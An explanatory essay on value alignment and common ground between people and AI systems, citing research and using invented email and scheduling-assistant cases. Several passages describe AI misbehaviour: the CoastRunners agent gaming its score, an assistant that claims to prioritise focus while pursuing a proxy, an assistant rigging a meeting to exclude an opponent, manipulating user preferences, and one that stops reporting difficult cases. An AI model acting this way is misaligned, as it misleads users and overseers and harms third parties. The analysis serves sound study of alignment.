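# Value alignment as common ground in human-AI collaboration

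## Values, goals and common ground in a shared task

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, value alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what the people it works for consider important. Common ground, an idea from the psychology and philosophy of language, is what partners in an activity know, believe or assume together. Both ideas apply when a person and an AI system share a task, because partners can agree on the facts and on who does what but still want different things from the result.

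*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a digital assistant that handles its user's correspondence while the user is away. A student writes to ask for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The user values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the user's name, citing the user's rules. But the user would have granted this extension, because the emergency is severe enough that care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had the information and the precedents but lacked the priorities behind them. An assistant that was better at writing emails would have worded the refusal better but still sent it.

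### Values, goals and preferences

Much of the research doesn't distinguish between values, goals and preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and found the three terms used interchangeably for whatever a system should align with. Hegemann and colleagues cite Smart and colleagues' review of 94 papers, which found that 79% did not say what values are and 82% used preferences in their place. The email case shows why the difference matters.

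A value is something a person treats as important across situations and ranks against other such things. This definition follows *Understanding values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), which distinguishes values from norms and attitudes because those usually concern specific actions or objects. The ranking matters at least as much as the list, since most people favour both consistency and kindness but differ over which should give way. Schwartz argues that almost any action bears on more than one value, so the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour. He adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. That would explain how the user in the example could brief the assistant in good faith and still leave out what mattered. If no earlier request had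 forced a choice between care and consistency, the user had no reason to think about which came first.

A goal is a concrete result that someone pursues in a particular task to serve one or more values. For example, the user's goal might be to treat this student's request the same way as the last five. McKinlay and colleagues point out that the values behind a goal may not be obvious from the goal itself. The user's refusals might serve fairness to the students who met the deadline, or just protect an orderly calendar. The sent emails would look the same in either case, but of the two users, only the one who cares about fairness could happily extend a deadline when no other student loses by it.

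A preference is a ranking of the available options, given someone's goals and values. Here the options include refusing, granting the extension, and holding the message until the user returns. In the earlier cases the user ranked refusal first, but in this one the user ranks it below granting, even though the user's values haven't changed. Past preferences are therefore evidence about values, but weak evidence for a case more serious than any before it.

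### Weights, rewards and policies

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights that a user and a system give to each goal in a shared task. In the study's game, a human commander and three robot scouts look for a safe path across unknown terrain. The scouts have four goals along the way: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. Each goal has a value weight, which is its share of the total importance, and the four weights add up to one. Yuan and colleagues call the set of weights a "value function", a term that elsewhere in machine learning usually means the reward an agent can expect from a given position onward.

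All four goals are worth something, so their weights matter only when the scouts have to give up some of one goal to achieve more of another. If time counts for more than resources, the scouts should walk past some of the gold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the scouts can take a direct route or a detour, and each route scores between 0 and 1 on how well it achieves each goal.

| Goal | Weights, commander A | Weights, commander B | Direct route | Detour |
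|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Investigate devices | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Explore the map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Collect resources | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A route's total is the sum of four products, each a goal's weight multiplied by the route's result on that goal. The direct route has the higher total for commander A (0.63 to 0.49), while the detour has the higher total for commander B (0.74 to 0.23). The commanders could therefore send the scouts by different routes even if they agreed on every number in the last two columns.

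A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions in this way, and so represents what an agent aims at. A weighted sum is one of its simplest forms. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses reward functions to formalize value alignment as a cooperative game in which a human and a robot both earn reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. A policy, by contrast, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, such as "Refuse every request for an extension."

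Different reward functions can produce the same decisions for a long time. In the email case, suppose there are two goals, treating students alike and relieving a student in trouble. Refusing an extension always earns 4 points, on the first goal only. Granting one earns points only on the second goal, equal to the severity of the trouble on a scale from 0 to 10. A user who weights the goals equally will refuse whenever the severity is below 4, while an assistant that puts 0.9 on equal treatment and 0.1 on relief will refuse every time. If all the earlier requests had a severity of 3 or less, both would have refused them all, so those precedents could not have revealed the difference in weights. When a family emergency arrives with a severity of 9, the user would grant the extension, by 4.5 points to 2, but the assistant would refuse it, by 3.6 to 0.9.

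Numbers like these make values look somewhat more measurable than they are. A weighted sum requires a common scale for all the goals, but McKinlay and colleagues describe values as abstract, dependent on context and often incommensurable, meaning that they share no such scale. They also report that people are bad at expressing their preferences as numbers. Furthermore, the weights describe the goals of a single task, not the values behind them. A commander who gives saving time a weight of 0.6 could be worried about the scouts or merely impatient.

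The scouting game and the inbox are both collaborative tasks, in which a person and a system depend on each other's information or actions to reach a result. In the game, only the commander has the weights, and only the scouts can see the terrain and move through it. In the inbox, the assistant writes and the user has the priorities. Some definitions also require shared goals, such as one quoted in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), in which team members "perform shared tasks to achieve the same valued goals". This definition assumes the agreement that was missing in the email case. If interdependence is the only requirement, the partners in a given team may or may not value the same things.

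### Common ground

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines common ground as everything that the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know, believe, perceive or merely assume it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) hold that all collective action depends on common ground, and their theory of grounding explains how people build it. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies the term to teams, describing common ground as necessary for interdependent action.

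It is easy to overlook that common ground requires people to be aware that they share a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with two ways of sending the same news. Betty can email Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, or she can send one message to both. Either way, both men know that she is coming, but only after the joint message can Fred say "Shall we take her to lunch?" and count on Barney to understand. When people act together, what each does depends on what they expect of the other, so they can't rely on a shared belief unless they know it is shared. If two friends each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon, each still has little reason to set out unless they also believe the other expects the same.

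Common ground need not be true. Fred and Barney could have it as common ground that Napoleon was Greek, and their conversation would run smoothly. But both partners must share an assumption for it to be common ground, however obvious it seems to one of them. The user who handed over the inbox may well have taken for granted that a family emergency is different, but the assistant had no matching assumption.

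Most of what follows does not depend on whether software can believe or be aware of anything, which is disputed. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, use "understands" operationally to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without claiming humanlike comprehension. Similarly, a system shares an assumption with its user if it represents the assumption and acts accordingly. It is aware of sharing the assumption, in this operational sense, if it also represents the user as holding it.

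### Facts, plans and priorities

Partners in a task can share facts about it, such as what the student wrote, when the thesis is due, what the rules are, and how the user answered last time. They can also share a plan for who does what and within which limits, and priorities for what to give up when they cannot have everything.

Research on teams describes much of what goes into a shared plan as a shared mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) defines a mental model as a knowledge structure that a person uses to describe, explain and predict the world. A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar models of their task and of each other's roles in it. Members who can foresee what their teammates will need and do can coordinate better. Lindley and colleagues add that the overlap need not be complete. A statistician and a biologist can work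 well together while knowing quite different things, as long as each understands the differences well enough to coordinate.

In the email case, the assistant had the facts and, as far as the story goes, the plan, which was to answer mail in the user's name and follow the user's rules. It did so and still sent the refusal. Lindley and colleagues similarly argue that in longer projects, shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because goals and plans can stay on file while their significance changes. They cite a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that context files, which give agents background on the work, raised running costs and did not generally improve task success. This finding counts against the hope that more documentation will solve the problem, although it does not directly concern priorities.

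Researchers differ on whether a shared mental model includes values. Yuan and colleagues include them in a team's shared mental model, along with goals and the current state of the task. Hegemann and colleagues, who built a questionnaire that asks users whether a system understands and acts on their values, argue that existing measures of trust, teaming and shared mental models do not capture whether user and system agree on what is worth pursuing. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If a shared mental model must include values, the user and the assistant did not have one. But they would have passed any test that covered only procedures and roles, so it is clearer to treat priorities separately.

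Priorities could be seen as facts about the user that can be added to the assistant's instructions, but such additions cover only the cases their writer thought of. The line "make exceptions for family emergencies" would have gotten the student in this email an extension. The next hard request may come from a student whose laptop has died, or who has been offered a job that starts in a week. To decide those cases, the assistant needs some idea of how much the user values consistency and what would justify giving it up. Even with a perfectly accurate record of the user's priorities, an assistant could still follow a policy that clears the inbox as fast as possible. No addition to the instructions removes this difficulty, because an assistant can know what someone cares about without acting on it.

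Yuan and colleagues write in their discussion that aligning values can greatly help a human and a machine establish common ground for a task. This is their interpretation, as their experiment compared weights and did not measure common ground itself. The claim is plausible, but matching values alone do not establish common ground. If a user's and a system's weights happened to match and neither had any sign of it, they would be in the position of Fred and Barney after the two separate emails. The user would still have good reason to check every reply before it went out.

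## What it takes for a system's values to match a user's

Whether an assistant's values match its user's depends on which of the assistant's values count and what about the user they should match, and neither is obvious.

### What the system pursues

Suppose a company builds a scheduling assistant and wants it to protect its users' time for focused work. Focus is hard to measure, so during training the engineers reward the assistant for every meeting request it settles without a complaint. The assistant learns to fill every gap in the calendar. Its training data also included the company's marketing, so when a user asks what it prioritizes, it answers that it prioritizes focus.

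The developers intended the assistant to protect focus, and the assistant states that it does, but it pursues something else. A system's pursued values are the priorities it acts on when it makes trade-offs. Only these determine whether the user has Thursday morning free, so these must match the user's values. Intended values still matter for holding developers to account. Stated values can be evidence of what a system will do, though Hegemann and colleagues cite a study that found discrepancies between the values language models state and the actions they choose.

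*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a real case in which a system pursued a different goal from the one its developers intended. They wanted an agent to finish the race in the computer game CoastRunners, and trained it to maximize its score as a proxy for that. The agent went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing. Gabriel warns that even a proxy that is almost right can lead to disaster when a system optimizes for it.

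Some mismatches between a system's values and its users' are deliberate. McKinlay and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent almost certainly acts as a proxy for some person or group, who may want things its users don't. For example, a provider may profit from collecting more data, while users want privacy. An assistant that collected the data would do what its developers intended but fail to match its users' values.

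### Six candidates on the user's side

Gabriel distinguishes six things about a person that an AI system could align with. These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A manager tells the scheduling assistant, "Book the design review as early as possible next week." Everyone's calendar is free from midnight on Monday. The manager usually moves such meetings to 7 p.m. and likes working late, but sleeps badly afterwards. The manager doesn't know that the test results for the review arrive at 2 p.m. on Wednesday. One designer leaves at 2:30 on Wednesdays to collect a child from school, and the manager believes that work should not make people miss family commitments.

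| The system aligns with | It does what | It books |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user literally says | Monday, midnight |
| Expressed intentions | the user means | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| Revealed preferences | the user's past behaviour suggests the user prefers | Monday, 7 p.m. |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | Wednesday, 7 p.m. |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | Wednesday, 2 p.m. |
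| Values | it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines this | Thursday, 9 a.m. |

Gabriel raises objections to all six. Few researchers want a system that takes instructions literally, like the god who granted King Midas's wish. Following the user's intentions is better, but understanding them may require understanding the whole culture behind the words, and a person's intentions can rest on a mistake, as the manager's do here. A fast system may also meet situations its user has formed no intentions about.

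A system can observe revealed preferences, but they are reliable only for choices that people actually face, which leaves out most emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and they adapt to what they can get. An employee who has never had a free afternoon may have stopped asking for one, and an assistant that learned from their calendar would treat afternoons as time for meetings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it.

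Informed preferences correct for ignorance, which is why the meeting moves to Wednesday. But Gabriel, following David Hume, argues that someone can have all the facts, reason well about means, and still want something that is bad for them, such as working until ten at night. The manager's interests include sleep, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what it is rational to want. Interests can still conflict with what is right, as when someone would benefit from stealing.

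Gabriel prefers aligning AI with values, because principles can combine some direction by the user with limits that protect others. This leaves open which principles to choose and who has the right to choose them. Gabriel also defines values more narrowly than psychological researchers such as Schwartz do. For Gabriel, values are beliefs about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. In the psychological sense, a liking for quiet mornings could also count as a value if it guided the person across situations. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition is too vague to put into practice. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, it proposes treating values as the criteria people apply for their own sake when making choices, rather than as a means to something else.

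On the psychological definition, matching a user's values differs from looking after the user's interests. If the manager has thought about it and ranks the project above a good night's sleep, an assistant that insists on the afternoon may be serving the manager's interests, but it is not matching the manager's values.

### What alignment research has used instead

Most research treats values as preferences, often implicitly. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the review that Hegemann and colleagues cite. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

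Of the papers reviewed, 79% left values undefined, 82% substituted preferences for values, and only 9% based values on principles. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. A typical study asked human raters or another language model which of two answers was better, then trained a system to produce more answers like the preferred one.

These percentages describe one part of the field. The four starting papers mostly concern training systems on human feedback, so it isn't surprising that the papers citing them rely on preferences. The 79% is also less reliable than the finding that preferences replace values. Annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were for this question,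 but it was 0.47 for the question about preferences and principles.

A rater's preference between two answers reflects several values and the particular situation. A manager might prefer a short reply to a long one because it saves time, or because the long one was rude to a client. Without the reason, a system working with the manager can't tell which reply the manager would want when the short one is rude.

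### Priorities, not a list

Because people rank their values against each other, a list of endorsed values is weak evidence of a match. If a user and an assistant both endorse the same five values, each could still rank them in any of 120 orders.

The system must be willing to give up as much of one thing for another as the user would, not just rank their values in the same order. Suppose the manager and the assistant both care most about speed, then about their colleagues' convenience. The manager's weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the assistant's are 0.9 and 0.1. A Monday slot scores 1 for speed and 0.2 for convenience, while a Thursday slot scores 0.4 and 1. The manager would choose Thursday, by 0.67 to 0.64, but the assistant would choose Monday, by 0.92 to 0.46.

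Some priorities don't work as weights. A user who keeps Saturdays free for religious reasons may refuse to give one up for any number of successful meetings, whereas a weighted sum usually gives up the Saturday if enough meetings are at stake. Gabriel raises a similar difficulty about rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good total. It may be hard to guarantee that a system respects such limits if it learns by maximizing a score. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that a person may have no settled preference between two options because the values behind them share no scale. Giving each option a single number hides this, since two numbers are always either equal or ranked.

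### A match that holds tomorrow

The precedents in the email case fitted two different sets of weights, and this is a general problem. Gabriel, following the computer scientists Ng and Russell, calls it degeneracy. For any observed behaviour, many reward functions would make it the best thing to do. One of them gives every action the same score, which makes any behaviour optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, even if one favours simpler explanations.

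In the email case, the user and the assistant at least had the same two goals. Two agents with different goals can also make the same choices for a while. Two assistants might both keep a user's Fridays free for a year, the first because the user spends Fridays with an elderly parent, and the second because it aims for a high rate of completed meetings and people often cancel on Fridays. If a client who never cancels then asks for a Friday meeting, the second assistant will accept at once.

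For a system's values to match a user's, they must also fit choices that haven't come up yet, including those in new contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward score is reasonable in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. But the judgements used in training are often about how well a system did one kind of thing, such as following instructions, and don't show what a person wants across contexts over a long period. A system could instead learn a separate score for each value and weight the scores differently in each context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as combining several narrow solutions, which may be good enough for a limited tool but not for an assistant that works across a person's life.

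To match a user's values across contexts, a system has to shift its priorities as the user's shift. A user may care most about speed when booking a plumber and most about tact when moving a meeting with a bereaved colleague.

Priorities also shift over time, which is one reason McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process. In their account, people and systems first identify the relevant values and turn them into something a system can act on, then check the result and correct it, often starting over. Their example is a social media user who at first wants entertainment and later wants to stop clicking carelessly. A recommender aligned with the user at first will become misaligned if it stays the same. Some changes are much faster. A care robot may have to change its priorities on the way from a patient's room to a nurse's.

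This definition rests on a broad but not exhaustive review. McKinlay and colleagues examined 172 papers from the literature up to November 2023, all from computer science or closely related fields. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all the papers, and 85 of them in full. They found that most evaluations used simulations or theoretical proofs, and that researchers had neglected checking and correcting. Treating alignment as a process still requires a definition of a match, since correction needs a target. It also means that a measurement shows only how well values matched when it was taken.

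### Concepts before values

A system can misjudge what a person values because it misjudges how the person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

In the main example, Alice is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes she knows she can reach the bakery will infer that she prefers the fast food place.

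Rane and colleagues modeled this with grid mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks with lighter squares, called notches, that a person could walk through. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches, and others treated the whole block as a wall. The researchers compared two ways of inferring what a walker wanted from its path. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the rewards that best explain the path, assuming the walker plans with the true map. It estimates P(R | path), where R is the reward function. The alternative estimates P(R, M | path), where M is the map as the walker understands it, so it infers both what the walker wants and what the walker thinks is possible.

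The methods did about equally well when walkers knew about the notches. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't know about them, and so reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% correctly inferred the preference in the hard case, and 98% or 99% did so in the other three cases.

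Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss in performance: γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D. Here D is the largest gap between the true map and the walker's, Rmax is the largest reward available, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90, and when γ is 0.99 it is 9,900. A small misunderstanding can therefore greatly reduce performance in a long task, although the usual loss may be smaller than this limit.

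The scheduling assistant could make the same kind of error. It treats every blank hour as free, but the manager never puts the school run in the calendar. After the manager declines several 3 p.m. meetings, the assistant wrongly infers that the manager dislikes afternoon meetings, or the people who asked for them.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) later generalized the claim, arguing that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. The maze study supports a slightly weaker claim, because its successful method worked out concepts and rewards together rather than settling the concepts first. The walkers also lacked knowledge of a shortcut, which is much simpler than a concept such as fairness, and the researchers specified in advance which feature people might misunderstand. The study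 does show that an observer who ignores how a person sees a task can get that person's values backwards.

### A test with moral concepts

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a related idea on moral judgements in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They reasoned that a learner generalizes from one action to others it treats as similar. A robot penalized for stealing a sweet should also become less likely to do other things its owner considers harmful, without having to try each one. It will do so only if it groups actions roughly as its owner does.

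The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers then got similarity scores for the same actions from a range of language models and measured how closely each model's scores correlated with the human ones. They gave each set of scores to a simple learning program, which had up to 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions and received a reward based on the human morality ratings. The program then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

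Programs that used more human-like similarity scores earned higher rewards and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. This held for most of ten separate scales, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action was, where human-like scores did not significantly help with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. In a control where the reward was the number of characters in the description, the human similarity scores were not the best guide, which makes it less likely that human-like scores help with everything.

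The evidence for full language models is much weaker. When nine of them played the game directly in text, most chose fewer than one immoral action on average, which left little room for differences between them. The correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues suggested that such models may need a harder task, but no one seems to have published one since.

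The experiment also tests only part of what a match requires. The program learned one scale at a time and never had to trade honesty for fairness. The ratings were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, not the judgements of one user. So the results support the claim that shared concepts help a system learn what people count as fair, but they don't show whether it would give fairness the same weight as a particular user does.

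### Harm to third parties

A system whose values perfectly matched its user's could be worse for everyone else. Suppose the manager wants to get a budget through and asks the assistant to schedule the vote for the one day when a part-time colleague who opposes it is away. An assistant with exactly the manager's priorities would send the invitations. Gabriel notes that some of people's preferences about how others should live are malicious. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single operator, whose instructions, intentions and preferences may all be unethical. Systems built to satisfy their users can also harm society without anyone intending it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the spread of misinformation online as an example.

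Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should align with norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with a user's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. A good human assistant learns how the boss likes things done but wouldn't rig a vote for them. Role norms also help when there is no clear preference to match. If the manager wants evenings free in January but fills them in March, those preferences don't settle what to do in April, but norms for how a good assistant handles such cases might.

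This proposal limits the requirement to match the user's values more than it replaces it. Even within its role, an assistant will do the job badly if it doesn't know how its user ranks speed and tact. Deciding who sets the norms is harder. McKinlay and colleagues point out that each method of combining people's values favours some people over others, and that designers and owners can easily end up with more influence than users. They also accept that some misalignment is tolerable. An image generator whose inoffensive pictures aren't to someone's taste does little harm, unlike a system that pushes one group towards longer prison sentences.

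I don't expect any measure of the fit between one user and one system to detect the rigged vote, because the assistant did well on that measure.

### Serving values without holding them

One could also object that a system doesn't need to share its user's values. An accountant can keep a church's books faithfully without believing in God. An assistant could likewise aim only to serve its user, and treat the user's values as information about how to do that. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game resembles this assistant.

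If pursued values are the priorities that govern trade-offs in action, much of the disagreement disappears. An assistant that reliably gives up speed for tact whenever its user would is pursuing the user's priorities in the sense that matters for the task, whether or not it has anything like conviction. When the user's priorities change, a system that serves the user's values may even work better than one that holds them as its own, because a system with fixed values would have to be rebuilt.

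McKinlay and colleagues, however, describe an agent whose only value is satisfying its stakeholders as flexible but unpredictable. They consider it safer to give a system well-defined values for its task, which others can inspect. The difference shows when the assistant has no evidence about what its user wants and must fall back on a default. Unless someone has chosen that default, nobody can say in advance how the assistant will treat the bereaved colleague.

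A system that aims to satisfy its user can also succeed by changing what the user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that optimizing for a person's current preferences risks shifting or manipulating them. For example, a manager whose assistant fills every gap in the calendar might stop minding after a year.

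## How common ground is built and what changes when it concerns values

A system and its user can share values without either knowing it. The theory of grounding explains how partners find out what they share, though the psychologists who developed it mostly studied agreement about words and objects, such as which blue cap goes on which tube.

### From saying something to sharing it

Clark and Brennan begin by observing that saying something isn't enough to get it across. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". Alan didn't succeed in asking his question until his "yeah" confirmed that Barbara had understood it.

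A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner says something and expects the other to give some sign of understanding it. In the acceptance phase, the other partner gives that sign and expects the first to recognize it. Either phase can contain smaller exchanges, as when Barbara checks the end of the question. For any part of an utterance, a listener may have noticed nothing, noticed only that someone spoke, heard the words, or understood what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have understood the start of Alan's question but heard the rest without understanding it.

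People want positive evidence that they have been understood, and the absence of complaints isn't enough. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms: acknowledgments such as "uh huh" or a nod, a relevant next turn such as an answer to a question, and continued attention. If every acknowledgment needed its own acknowledgment, a conversation would never end. A relevant next turn avoids this because it shows that the listener has understood while also moving the conversation on.

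How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on their purpose. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion requires partners to mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for what they are currently doing. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time, but few people would repeat gossip back this way. Partners can also set different criteria from each other. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied.

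People also try to minimize their combined effort, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. It is often easier to say something rough and let the other person help fix it than to plan a perfect sentence. A nod across a table takes almost no effort, but every email reply means starting up again, so people try to do more in each email. An assistant that answers mail overnight has few easy ways to check what its user meant, and the user has little reason to write more instructions than seem necessary.

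### The figure-matching experiment

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students talk about 12 abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. The partners sat on either side of an opaque screen with identical sets of cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange them the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time.

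One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Descriptions became shorter in the same way across the pairs.

| Average across pairs | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed in one simple exchange | 18% | 84% |
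| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

The pairs made errors only 2% of the time, so they weren't giving up accuracy to save words. In round 1, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled, but in round 6 they shrank by only 0.4. Some of the shortening came from having fewer cards left to confuse, which let the director say less. That doesn't explain the difference between rounds, because it should shorten descriptions by as much in the last round as in the first. Descriptions shrank less in round 6 because the pairs already had short names that both had accepted. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could reply.

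The students in this experiment wanted the same result, and each round had a right answer. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that later studies confirmed the theory's predictions for partners with different goals and different expertise. But the theory predicts how people come to understand each other's references, and people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what matters.

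### Knowing that the other knows

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show that a reference can be misunderstood even when both partners know the relevant fact and one knows that the other knows it. In one of their stories, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction. Ann sees the correction and Bob's circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. If Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though both know the film is *Monkey Business* and Ann knows that Bob knows.

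Requiring one more layer of knowledge would solve the problem in this story, but Clark and Marshall show how to write another story in which the new layer is not enough either, and so on without end. In principle, Ann would have to check infinitely many conditions before speaking, yet people refer to things within seconds.

People could check only the first few layers of nested beliefs, as many formal models do. Clark and Marshall think people may do this occasionally but not as a rule. They say one drink can be enough to make people lose track of anything beyond four layers. Children of six to eight already seem to refer to things successfully much of the time, but in one study fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle nested knowledge such as "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows".

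Clark and Marshall's own answer is that people look for one piece of evidence that supports every layer at once. Suppose Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention at the same time and can reason as she does. From this she could work out that Bob knows about the candle, that he knows she knows, and as many further layers as she liked, so she doesn't need to work out any of them. Adapting the philosopher David Lewis, they say that A and B mutually know a fact *p* if there is some basis *G* that meets three conditions:

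1. Both have reason to believe *G*.
2. *G* shows both of them that the other has reason to believe it too.
3. *G* shows both of them that *p*.

The weaker the evidence, the more the partners have to assume. They have to assume very little about a candle they can both see. If someone has only mentioned a candle, they must also assume that the listener understood the remark and remembers it.

Both partners must also rely on the same basis. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines a father and son who both think they have settled that the father will be home at six. The father is relying on a note the son never read, and the son on a note the father never got. They agree, but neither is justified in counting on it. Something similar could happen if a user wrote "family emergencies come first" on a settings page the assistant never loaded, while the assistant inferred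 the same rule from old mail and took the user's silence as approval.

Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which rests on belonging to the same community, from personal common ground, which rests on what two people have experienced together. Two strangers who discover that they both love classical music can each assume the other knows what a minor key is. If one of them is an eye doctor, the other can assume that the doctor knows about eye diseases, even if the other knows little about them. Clark counts values among the things that members of an occupation share. An assistant that knows its user is a teacher could therefore start from what teachers usually care about, such as treating students alike. But teachers disagree about when a student's hardship should outweigh equal treatment, and the assistant can learn this teacher's view only through experience with them.

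### Accepting without believing

People can also go along with something without believing it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, first treats common ground as common belief, meaning that everyone believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. But partners also make temporary assumptions, and sometimes they all know that they are pretending. Stalnaker therefore bases common ground on acceptance, meaning that partners treat something as true for the purposes of the conversation and believe that the others do too.

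Collaborators can accept a value for a shared task without holding it themselves. A colleague who cares more about rules than about hardship can still accept, while covering someone's inbox, that hardship comes first. An assistant could do the same, whether or not it has values of its own. Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, objects that the notion of acceptance is too vague to test. Keiser tried several ways of making it precise, and none gave a clear, non-circular check on the theory's predictions. The problem is smaller in a shared task, because accepting a priority means giving something up for it. A colleague who says that hardship comes first but refuses every request for an extension hasn't accepted that priority in any useful sense.

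Stalnaker also explains how something can become common ground without anyone stating it. If Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister, she takes it for granted that she has a sister, and Bob will normally assume this too from then on. A user who writes "I can't let her down a second time" introduces a priority in much the same way, and an assistant that reads the message only for instructions will miss it.

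Partners usually take cooperation for granted as well. In 2005 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues argued that joint activity depends on a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to keep the work coordinated. The parties agree to repair misunderstandings and to give up some of their own short-term goals when the joint work requires it. An assistant that stopped reporting difficult cases because the reports slowed it down would break this agreement, even if it ranked consistency and care as its user does.

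### Four levels

Applied to values, the theory suggests four levels at which a system and its user can be in step.

| Level | What holds | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | The system acts on the user's priorities | The assistant grants the extension |
| Knowledge | The system's estimate of those priorities is correct | The assistant's notes put serious hardship above consistency |
| Second-order knowledge | The user knows what the system takes the priorities to be | The user has read the notes |
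| Mutual knowledge | Each knows that the other knows | The user has approved the notes, and the assistant has a record of the approval |

A higher level doesn't guarantee the ones below it. A user can read the notes, for example, and discover that they are wrong.

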